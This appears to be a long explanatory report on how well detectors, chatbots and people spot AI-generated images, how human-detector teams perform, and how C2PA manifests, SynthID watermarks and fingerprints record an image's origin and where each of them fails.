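Some of the chatbots' success depends on text around the image. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the synthetic images both as posted and cropped to the picture itself. Cropping reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's hit rate from 62% to 34%, because it often removed a caption or a visible mark from the generator. The chatbots' training data may also have included some of these pictures, or reports exposing them, in which case the results overstate how well the chatbots would detect new fakes.

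| Detector | Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial tool of late 2024 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 71% | about 1% |
| BitMind, 2026 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | about 83% | about 9% |
| B-Free, the best conventional detector | WildAIGC-Bench | 36% | 3% |
| FakeVLM, a chatbot specialised in detection | WildAIGC-Bench | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | WildAIGC-Bench | 60% | 2% |

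Gemini's rates give a d′ of about 2.4, higher than people achieved in any of the experiments on human judgement, though those used different images. Its response bias, c, is about +0.95, which means it strongly favours answering "real". B-Free has a similar bias and a d′ of 1.5. Lower thresholds for calling an image fake would catch more fakes, but they can't reverse the whole drop in performance, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and all ten conventional detectors also had lower AUCs than their averages on other collections.

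### Why detectors fail

#### New generators

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an AUC above 0.998 on current deepfakes. Its hit rate fell by more than 30% on deepfakes made with techniques from six months later. Most of its predictive power came from single frames rather than movement, so detectors for still images probably have the same problem.

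Regular retraining helps detectors recognise images from new generators. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's detector on images from recent generators. The November 2025 version, which had not trained on any of those generators, had an AUC of 0.842. The January and April 2026 versions, which had trained on other images from them, reached 0.891 and 0.902.

A new generator can be easy to detect. In *REALIS*, which covers 42 generators, one that the detectors had never trained on was among the easiest. The way a generator builds its pictures may matter more than its age. In another test, BitMind's detector was nearly perfect on 18 of 21 generators but had an AUC of only 0.856 on Hourglass, which creates pixels directly. Most current generators make a compact code and then expand it into a picture, and Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of that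 expansion. This explanation is unconfirmed, and some other generators without that step were easy to detect.

#### Compression and resizing

Many of the traces detectors look for are in the finest detail of an image, which compression discards. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images. The misjudged files typically contained 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the rest, so they were more heavily compressed. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail, because it blends neighbouring pixels. BitMind's AUC on face swaps fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after compression, and to 0.799 after the testers reduced the images to 128 pixels.

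In practice, images rarely undergo only one such change. *REALIS* tested detectors on images put through random chains of up to five alterations. On the hardest set, the best conventional detector had an AUC of 0.550 as supplied, and the best one retrained on the paper's data reached 0.752. Detectors also flagged more of the real photographs as synthetic after processing. A genuine picture that people have forwarded many times may therefore be more likely to be flagged than the original file.

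#### Partial edits

Most detectors give one score to the whole picture, so a small synthetic area may change that score very little. BitMind's detector almost always scored images edited with a tool called LaMa higher than real ones (AUC 0.98), but it flagged only 41% of the edited images at the standard threshold.

*WildAIGC-Bench* includes an edited photograph that had been used as evidence that somebody had cleared a fire hazard. The edit removed two parked vehicles, and everything else looked the same as in the original. None of the 24 tested systems flagged the edit while accepting the original. For 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the systems accepted both pictures.

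#### Deliberate evasion

An attacker can alter an image in ways that mislead a detector but that a viewer would barely notice. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on images that other researchers had altered to mislead seven different detectors. Its AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.821 with moderate changes and to 0.695 with the strongest. Attacks made for one detector can therefore work on another, so keeping a detector's design secret is only a partial defence.

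### Judging tools by their usefulness

A detector can score well on all these measures and still be of little use to a journalist who can't afford it or understand its results. WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, drew up the TRIED benchmark to address this. It is a checklist rather than a collection of test images. As explained by anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, it asks whether a tool

- works on the poor-quality material that people encounter in practice,
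- explains its results and its limits,
- is affordable and usable for the people it is meant to serve,
- performs fairly across regions, languages and groups of people,
- receives regular updates, and leaves public use when they stop,
- fits in with other methods of verification.

The benchmark's criteria come from interviews and from cases that fact-checkers brought to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers with forensic experts. In one case, journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labelled the original as manipulated. The experts, who had better tools, reached a firm conclusion. Fact-checkers also said they struggled to interpret confidence scores, and a score of 90% can mean very different things. The benchmark favours tools that point to the suspicious part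 of an image and warn users about material unlike their training data.

Experts told WITNESS that popular training collections consist largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label non-white faces as fake. In a case from Ghana, darker skin and heavy compression together made a politician's video difficult to analyse. Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference by skin colour in their image tests, but the detectors did so badly overall that a difference would have been hard to find. Language matters mainly for audio. Experts struggled with a recorded conversation from Sudan because their tool could not process the local language.

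Some of these aims conflict. Explaining in detail how a detector works helps honest users but also people who want to evade it, so anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing the tool's purpose and the types of media it covers, but not its code or the exact patterns it uses. The checklist can guide a newsroom's choice, but it produces no common score, so it can't show which of two tools makes fewer mistakes.

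### How much a verdict proves

Detectors don't get tired, and a fixed model gives the same file the same score every time. But a detector that misjudges a picture will repeat the mistake wherever that file appears, and a second detector often makes the same mistake. For 37% of the synthetic images in *WildAIGC-Bench*, at least three quarters of the 24 systems wrongly labelled the image real. Yu and colleagues also paired conventional detectors with chatbots and counted an image as fake if either flagged it. Only 35 of the 80 pairings had higher balanced accuracy than the chatbot alone, since the extra false alarms often outweighed the extra fakes caught.

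A flag from B-Free is also much stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". B-Free flagged 36.3% of the synthetic images and 3.1% of the real ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 12. It labelled 63.7% of the synthetic images and 96.9% of the real ones "real", a ratio of about 0.66. If a picture had an even chance of being synthetic beforehand, a flag would raise that chance to 92%, while a verdict of "real" would lower it only to 40%, so it would be a serious mistake to treat "no AI detected" as proof of authenticity.

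Even a correct result from a detector covers only how an image was made, so no detector could have shown where the photograph of the graves at Minab was taken. A detector may also correctly flag a photograph for AI use when someone only sharpened it and the event it shows took place. To check a claim made with a picture, people need the picture's source, other views of the scene or witnesses.

Such evidence matters most when a picture or video is real and somebody denies it. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. WITNESS's experts concluded that it was authentic, but found it hard to support that conclusion because they could only report that they had found no manipulation.

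## What happens when a person and a detector decide together

A person and a detector can share the work of checking images in several ways. Most often, the person sees the detector's score and then decides. A platform can also have the detector sort the images first and send a person only those it flags, or only those with mid-range scores. Or the person and the detector can judge each image separately, and a fixed rule, such as averaging, combines their verdicts.

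Using a detector to sort images first makes the reviewer's work manageable and raises the proportion of synthetic images they see. Suppose 1% of a million images are synthetic, and a detector catches 58% of them while flagging 1% of the real ones, as BitMind's did on one collection at its stricter setting. It would flag 5,800 synthetic images and 9,900 real ones, so more than a third of the flagged images would be synthetic. One person working at the intelligence analysts' pace could review them in about 15 working days. A reviewer with the same error rates as the volunteers whom Tan and colleagues tested on photographs from legal disputes would clear about 6,400 of the real images, but also about 2,000 of the synthetic ones. The detector would miss another 4,200 synthetic images, which the reviewer would never see.

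This calculation assumes that images that fool the detector are no more likely than others to fool the reviewer. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the second check adds little.

### The condition for a gain

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for a person who forms an opinion and then sees the machine's. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and m the machine's. When the two disagree, let a be the share of correct advice that the person accepts and b the share of incorrect advice. If their errors are independent, and the person never abandons an answer that the machine shares, the pair's accuracy is

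pm + p(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − p)ma

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly holds firm, and where the person rightly gives way. Subtracting m shows that the pair beats the machine alone only if

p(1 − m)(1 − b) > (1 − p)m(1 − a)

A person and a machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. This is hard when the machine is much more accurate than the person. Someone who guesses, paired with a machine that is right 97% of the time, would have to accept about 97% of its correct advice just to match its accuracy, even if they rejected all of its wrong advice.

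### Faces and videos

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found almost the same gap between people and detectors. They asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN. The students judged 67% of the real faces and 69% of the synthetic ones to be real, so they did no better than chance. One detector was right 97% of the time, and another, which analyses frequency patterns, was right 79% of the time.

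On video, however, people did better than the detectors. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips, half of them deepfakes, and were right 63% of the time, compared with 49% and 39% for two video detectors. The better detector flagged 83% of the deepfakes but also 86% of the genuine clips, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling them apart.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement gives people useful cues that the detectors use less well. The choice of detectors and images probably matters at least as much. The image detectors specialise in finding traces left by GANs, whereas the team deliberately chose video detectors that had not been trained on the collection it used. The researchers also excluded synthetic faces with visible warping, which removed clues people could have used.

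The results don't show that machines are generally better with still images. Tan and colleagues found that CNNDetect, apparently the same network that scored 97% on faces, caught 1.2% of 1,200 synthetic images from recent generators.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that people and AI should collaborate, but they did not test people and detectors working together. Their results better support choosing the better judge for each task, since the students had little to add on faces and the detectors had little to add on videos. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, the team is now investigating what information people and machines each use.

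### What happens when people see the machine's answer

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of people working with a detector that had won a large international competition. The researchers recruited 304 people to watch short videos of unknown actors, and half the videos were deepfakes. Participants used a slider to show how confident they were that each video was real or fake. The website then displayed the detector's estimate of the probability that the video was a deepfake, and participants could move the slider again.

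With the detector's help, participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but the detector alone scored 80%. Participants changed their confidence in 24% of cases and reversed their judgement in 12%. On the 40 videos that the detector judged correctly, accuracy improved by about 10 percentage points. On the 10 where it was wrong or undecided, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, and by 18 points on one very blurry deepfake.

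The detector did more damage when it was confidently wrong about famous people. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake, and after participants saw this score, the share who judged the video correctly dropped from 56% to 34%. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, which it scored at 8%, the share fell from 70% to 55%. Viewers could consider whether these men would speak English or say such things, while the detector only analysed faces, yet some viewers gave up a correct answer for the detector's.

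The formula helps explain the overall result. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of correct contrary advice and 20% of incorrect contrary advice. With those rates, the formula predicts that a person who is right 66% of the time and a machine that is right 80% of the time will together reach about 73%, as they did here. This match is not an independent test, because the experiment supplied one of the ten datasets. The detector was also unusually accurate on these 50 videos. It scored only 65% on the full set of 4,000 they came from, and at that accuracy the formula predicts about 69% for the pair.

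### Keeping the two verdicts apart

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which the person never sees the machine's answer. If the person and the machine agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without advice, breaks the tie. The team simulated this procedure using answers that people had already given, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, and on the deepfake videos it was more accurate by 4.6 points.

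The gain requires extra work, since 42% of the deepfake judgements needed a second person. The procedure also fails when the first person and the machine make the same mistake, because nobody looks again. When the machine was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than advice, but it did better overall because the machines were right 77% of the time. It is a poor choice when people are close to guessing, as with StyleGAN2 faces, because the tie-breaker would be guessing too.

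Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, combined judgements that 200 people and 95 detectors made separately on two sets of videos. For each video, they calculated one average for the people and one for the detectors, giving more weight to the more accurate members of each group, and then took the midpoint. On a standard collection of videos, the people's average was right 89.0% of the time, the detectors' 86.9% and the midpoint 94.1%. On phone videos of people at home, the people's average was right 92.8% of the time, the detectors' only 60.7% and the midpoint 92.4%.

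The first result is good evidence that people and detectors erred on different videos. Postiglione and colleagues also stress that the two groups never made a confident mistake on the same video, but this adds little evidence. On the standard collection of about a thousand videos, the detectors made only one such mistake and the people made 19, so an overlap would have been surprising even if their errors were unrelated. The method is also labour-intensive, because each video needed about six people.

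### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough. Berger and colleagues cite research finding that it occurs especially when people are short of time and know that the machine usually outperforms them. It can occur even when people think poorly of the machine. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

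Automation bias is a particular danger when a machine passes its doubtful cases to people, because those are the cases it is most likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered incorrectly. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped on the questions it had answered correctly but gave no meaningful benefit on the others, where people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A moderator who receives an uncertain image would therefore do better to judge it before seeing the detector's score.

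The opposite error is to dismiss correct advice. This was the larger problem in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, where people rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. They could barely tell good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.4) and leaned towards keeping their own answer (c of about +0.6). These figures are calculated from the pooled rates, counting acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm.

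Part of the reason may be social. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers gained less from an AI's recommendations when others could see how much they relied on the AI. The content of the advice may also matter. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, suggests that people resist a machine that confidently accuses someone. If the same applies to images, reviewers might be too slow to accept a correct verdict of "synthetic".

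An explanation might help people decide when to believe a detector, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced its score. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, compared highlights from 16 explanation methods with the places where 100 people saw signs of AI. For each specific reason for suspicion, such as faulty perspective or nonsensical writing, the best match scored between 0.18 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical maps. People tended to choose faces and hands, while the detectors seemed to rely on combinations of fine image features. A reviewer who sees a highlighted patch of wall may be unable to tell whether the detector found a real trace or made a mistake, and a highlighted hand may look more convincing without being better evidence.

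### When a pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

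Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface for fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. The table adds the results for deepfake videos.

| Task | People | Machine | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, with advice | 55% | 73% | 69% |
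| Bird photographs, with advice | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Deepfake videos, with advice (Groh and colleagues) | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Standard deepfake videos, group averages (Postiglione and colleagues) | 89.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Home videos, group averages (Postiglione and colleagues) | 92.8% | 60.7% | 92.4% |

For images, it is hard to know whether a person or a detector will be more accurate, because a detector's accuracy depends so much on which generator made the picture. This makes it hard to apply the obvious policy of using the detector alone where it is better and pairing it with a person where people are better. Even if the pair never does better than its more accurate member, using both may still be safer than relying on one that might turn out to be the less accurate.

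The pooled experiments may also underestimate what pairs can do, because most gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten gave participants the right answers as feedback. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, pairs did 0.31 worse than the better member. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. No experiment compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

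### Photographs as evidence in court

Tan and colleagues also tested four chatbots on the kinds of disputed photographs that their volunteers judged. The volunteers had mistaken real photographs for synthetic ones and synthetic ones for real at similar rates, whereas none of the chatbots flagged any of the 200 real photographs as synthetic. But the chatbots caught only 44% of the synthetic images on average, and 6% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest generator to detect. The volunteers caught 48.5% of the Gemini images, which is no better than guessing.

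As with the detector B-Free, a flag from these chatbots is much stronger evidence than a verdict of "real". If an image had a 50% chance of being synthetic, a typical "real" verdict would lower that chance only to 36%, or to 48% if any fake was likely to come from the generator whose images are hardest to detect.

Asking more chatbots helps less than it seems to, because they often miss the same images. All four missed 39% of the synthetic images, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between any two chatbots' correct answers was 0.66 to 0.84, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between the volunteers' and any chatbot's.

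People and chatbots also gave different reasons. One synthetic image showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. All four chatbots judged it to be real, and one cited the natural textures and lighting. A volunteer rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. A juror could contribute this kind of everyday knowledge.

Most volunteers were right and most chatbots were wrong on 18.8% of the images, while the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. No real judge would always know which group to believe, but even one who did would have been right only about 85% of the time.

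Stated confidence gives some indication of accuracy, but mainly when it comes from people. The volunteers were right about 30% of the time at the second-lowest level of confidence and 82% at the highest. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 out of 7, but only 29% at level 7. The mix of images exaggerates this reversal, because the model's confident errors were failures to flag fakes and six sevenths of the images it saw were synthetic. Still, a juror told that the software was "very certain" would have been misled. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found a similar difference with newer models, which were more accurate than young adults but worse at judging how sure to be.

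Tan and colleagues argue that courts should treat visual evidence as open to challenge and combine trained reviewers with software and records of an image's origin. That seems right, but they tested neither judges nor jurors. Their volunteers saw small images they could not enlarge and had no testimony or case file to consult. The volunteers also knew that some images were fake, whereas a court often hears of that possibility only from the side that wants the picture excluded. The study can't show how a jury would weigh a detector's report against a witness who testifies to having taken the photograph.

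### What makes human review a real check

Reviewers need time, and it is most useful when they can spend it looking for evidence outside the picture. Groh's participants spent a median of 22 seconds on each video but only 3 seconds reconsidering it after they saw the detector's prediction. That is enough time to accept or ignore the prediction, but hardly enough to investigate why it differs from their own view. Looking at the video for longer would not necessarily have helped, since slower answers were less accurate in both this experiment and the legal-evidence study.

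Only this kind of independent evidence helps with images that deceive both people and software. Reviewers can also keep their own judgement independent by recording a verdict before they see the detector's score. If the two disagree, the image needs more work.

The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the detector, a condition the EDPS includes in its account of meaningful oversight. Formal permission may not be enough if an employer asks for a written justification only when the reviewer disagrees with the detector, because agreeing then takes less work. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that incentive to agree.

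Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that, without feedback, people relied on good and bad assistants equally. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people who reassessed deepfakes after learning the right answers improved, but they still repeated many old mistakes and made some new ones.

In ordinary work, often nobody finds out whether an image was real. An employer can still give reviewers feedback by mixing images of known origin into the queue, including some from recent generators, and telling reviewers afterwards how they did. The same images would show how many of the detector's mistakes the reviewers correct and how many of its correct verdicts they overturn. If they overturn more correct verdicts than wrong ones, the human check is making the decisions less accurate.

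## How provenance metadata and watermarks record where an image came from

A reviewer who can't tell whether an image is real by looking at it can check whether it came with a record of its origin. This check doesn't get harder as generators produce more realistic images, but it depends on someone having recorded the origin when the image was made and on that record reaching the viewer.

Cameras write the date, time and settings into most digital photographs as Exif metadata, but anyone can edit those entries, for example to give an old photograph of a flood today's date. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examine more dependable methods: digitally signed provenance metadata, watermarks hidden in the image itself, and fingerprints kept in a database. Their employer, Microsoft, helped to found the group behind the main standard for signed metadata.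 They nonetheless conclude that no method is foolproof, and they expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all of them.

### How a photograph gets a signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes an open standard for signed provenance metadata. A record in this format is called a C2PA manifest, and apps usually show it to users as "Content Credentials".

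Suppose a railway engineer photographs Carlisle Bridge at 01:30 with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first runs the image data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, and changing a single pixel produces a different one. The camera then writes several statements about the picture, called assertions, and lists them in a claim with a hash of each. Finally, it signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, defines the manifest as the assertions, claim and signature bound together. A simplified manifest might look like this:

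| Part | Contents for this photograph |
|---|---|
| Assertion about origin | Captured by a camera at 01:30 on 4 December 2025 |
| Assertion about the image data | Hash of the image: 7f3a…c912 |
| Claim | List of the two assertions, with a hash of each, and the name of the software that wrote it |
| Signature | A code computed from the claim with the camera's private key |
| Certificate | The signer's identity and the public key that matches the private one |
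| Time-stamp | Signed confirmation from a separate service that the signature existed by 01:40 |

Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with access to the private key could have produced it. If a forger changes 01:30 to 03:30, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature no longer matches.

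Legitimate edits also require a new signature. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the image data change and no longer match the camera's hash. Editing software that supports the standard writes a second manifest with a new hash and a description of the edit, and signs it with its own key. It keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends doing this only after significant events, because each manifest requires a signature and sometimes a connection to an online service. To change only the record, for example by deleting an assertion, the software can add an "update manifest" without altering the picture.

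The newspaper can add its own signature when it publishes the photograph. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers so that software can recognise such signatures, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*.

A reader's software then validates the record. It checks the signature, confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer on an approved list, and recomputes the picture's hash to compare it with the one in the manifest. According to C2PA's security guidance, the group maintains the list of approved issuers, and every validator must recognise it. After the certificate expires, the time-stamp shows that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. It also allows an issuer to cancel only the signatures made after a particular moment, such as the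 theft of a key.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves that someone with access to a particular key signed its statements and that the image has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

Accurate metadata about the camera does not establish what the scene means. A signing camera would record and sign a staged accident just as it would a real one. A valid manifest could have been used to rebut viewers' claims that the Rafah food video was AI-generated, but not the charge that it was propaganda.

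Manifests are most useful when somebody disputes a genuine picture. For the photograph of the graves at Minab, a manifest from a trusted camera, recording the time and place, would have been strong evidence against both false accusations, that AI had made it and that it showed Indonesia. Without a manifest, forensic experts can often report only that they found no manipulation, as with the politician's video in Ghana. Alt News defended the photograph of the graves without a digital signature, so Young and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. Still, checking a signature takes seconds, much less time than an investigation like Alt News's.

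AI generators can sign their pictures too, and the manifest then records that AI made or edited the image. This record is also easy to misread. If someone uses an AI tool to erase a speck from a genuine war photograph, the manifest will correctly record the use of AI, but an app that displays only "edited with AI" could make the whole photograph look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing where in the picture the edit occurred and, where possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

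### Why a missing manifest says little

Most images have no manifest. Most cameras don't write one, and many manifests are lost before the image reaches the viewer, which can happen without any intent to deceive. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads and downloads can strip metadata from a file, and converting the format, resizing the picture or taking a screenshot can break the record or fail to carry it over.

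A missing manifest is weak evidence that an image is synthetic. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs reach viewers with a valid camera manifest and no synthetic images do. A missing manifest is then certain for a synthetic image and 98% likely for a genuine one, a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02. If the image had an even chance of being synthetic beforehand, the missing manifest would raise that chance to only 50.5%. The 2% is invented, but the result would hardly change at 5%.

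### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark can survive many of the changes that destroy a manifest, because it is part of the picture. An encoder makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice but together carry a signal. A matching decoder later estimates whether a copy of the picture contains that signal. The signal may indicate only that the picture was made with a particular company's AI, or it may contain an identification number.

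Compression and cropping damage the signal, so the decoder has to accept partial matches above a set threshold. Suppose the encoder hides a pattern of 100 ones and zeros, and the decoder reads 100 digits from every picture it checks. An unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by chance. The table shows how often an unmarked picture would reach the threshold by chance, and how much damage a marked picture could suffer before the decoder missed it.

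| Matching digits required | Unmarked pictures wrongly matched, per billion | Wrong digits a marked picture can have |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | about 28 million | 40 |
| 70 of 100 | about 39,000 | 30 |
| 75 of 100 | about 280 | 25 |
| 80 of 100 | about 1 | 20 |

As with a detector, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. But a detector has to infer from the content whether AI made the picture, whereas the decoder looks for a signal that somebody put there on purpose. The two groups of pictures are therefore much further apart, and a designer can choose a threshold with hardly any false alarms that still tolerates considerable damage. (Real watermarks use different signals, and their errors need not behave like coin tosses, so the exact numbers would differ.)

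A watermark with an identification number can also recover a lost manifest. The company that made the image keeps a copy of the manifest in a database, and the number in the watermark shows which one to fetch. If a social media platform removed the metadata but left the image data untouched, the picture's hash still matches the recovered manifest, and the result is as strong as if the manifest had never been lost. If the platform also compressed the picture, the hashes differ, and the watermark links the picture to a record but can't show what has changed since. Young and colleagues advise against presenting these weaker results to the public as certain, though investigators may find them useful.

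Attackers can remove watermarks and may be able to forge them. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed nearly all the watermarks they targeted with little loss of image quality, and other work in which AI editing destroyed marks that could withstand ordinary compression. They also rate watermarks less resistant to forgery than signed metadata, so someone might add a mark to a real photograph to make it seem synthetic. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are weaker still, because novices can remove or copy them.

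Some pictures are also difficult to watermark. Those made only of black and white dots, with no grey, leave little room for changes that nobody will notice, and there is no robust technique for marking them yet.

### SynthID and the tools that read it

Google's AI tools put a watermark called SynthID into the images, video and audio they make. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind designed the watermark to remain readable after cropping, compression, filtering and screenshots.

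Google's SynthID has become the most important watermark for images largely because competitors have adopted it. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding it to images generated through ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its developer interface. That month Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026). By 7 October the figure was more than 180 billion, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). If the two figures count the same things, that is more than half a billion new items a day. The totals show how widely companies apply the mark, but not how many marked pictures people share or how many still have a readable mark.

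On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID Detector, its tool for detecting the mark, to everyone. Before then, only selected testers could use it. Other people had to rely on Google's chatbot, Gemini, which could read only marks from Google's own tools, or OpenAI's website, which could read only marks from OpenAI's. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". It can also highlight the part of an image that contains the mark, which helps to distinguish a wholly synthetic picture from a photograph with one edited area.

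Users of Google's SynthID Detector have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that the terms bar bulk queries and that Google deletes uploads after giving a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. A journalist might reasonably hesitate to upload a confidential photograph because Google keeps this signature.

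These restrictions improve security, whatever Google's reasons for them. Anyone trying to remove a watermark can use a public decoder to check whether the attempt worked, and keep trying until it does. Young and colleagues warned of this before the detector opened, and recommended safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys. A login and a query limit make such attempts slower and easier to trace but can't prevent them.

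A positive result is strong evidence that an AI tool created or edited at least part of the image. Simons's view that it "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file goes slightly too far, because the mark also appears on edited photographs and can be forged. SynthID had already exposed the schoolbag picture that an Iranian embassy posted during the war.

Watermarking may help most with images that people and chatbots fail to recognise as AI-generated. Tan and colleagues found that chatbots missed almost all images from Gemini 3 Pro Image and that volunteers did no better than guessing. Google, which owns that generator, marks its images with SynthID, so a decoder could identify many of them if the watermark was still readable.

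A negative result is weak evidence that an image is real, because a check can find only marks that participating companies added and that are still intact. If 30% of the synthetic images a newsroom received had a readable SynthID mark, a negative result would lower the probability that an image was synthetic from 50% to about 41%. OpenAI's own checking tool therefore gives no conclusion when it finds nothing.

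### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting leaves the image unchanged. Software computes a short code from the picture and looks for a similar code in a database. The code is a "soft" hash, computed from a simplified version of the picture, which the software makes by, for instance, dividing the picture into squares. Slight edits barely change the simplified version, so the code stays the same or nearly the same. The hash in a C2PA manifest would not work for this, because altering one pixel changes it completely.

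Platforms use fingerprints to find new copies of harmful or illegal images they already know about. In the same way, once fact-checkers had exposed a fake picture of a collapsed bridge, a platform could search for other copies without asking anyone to judge each one. A generator company could also store a fingerprint of every image it made, though storage costs would rise with the size of the database.

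Two different pictures can have the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person look at each possible match. The company must then store at least a small copy of every image as well as its code, which costs more. They conclude that fingerprints can't support confident public verdicts but are useful in investigations where someone has time to examine the matches.

### How the methods compare

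The methods fail in different circumstances.

| | C2PA manifest | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| After compression | No longer matches the image, unless the software signs a new manifest | Usually readable | Usually still matches |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often readable | Often still matches |
| Resistance to forgery | Strong if the key and the signing device are secure | Weaker | Fairly strong, though false matches occur |
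| Whose cooperation it needs | The maker of the camera, generator or editing software | The generator's developer | Whoever stored the original's fingerprint |
| What it can tell a viewer | Who signed, when, and which edits they declared | Usually which company's AI | That a similar image is in a database |

Manifests are detailed and hard to forge but easy to lose, while watermarks last longer but contain less information. This is why OpenAI and Google now use both. A screenshot of a ChatGPT image loses the manifest but probably keeps the watermark.

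Every method that identifies AI images depends on someone cooperating when the image is made. Anyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can choose not to mark its pictures, and Young and colleagues assume that malicious images from such models will carry no mark. Watermarks therefore work best against people who share AI images carelessly or don't know the images are marked, since a careful deceiver will use a different generator. Signed photographs have an advantage here because the photographer usually wants people to believe the picture and so has a reason to keep the record.

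### Adoption in late 2026

In a 2025 audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38% of image generators had adequate watermarking. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID, and because a few popular services produce a large share of all AI images, the proportion of images with a watermark may now be well above the proportion of generators that add one. The number of generators without watermarks still matters, because people who want unmarked images can seek them out.

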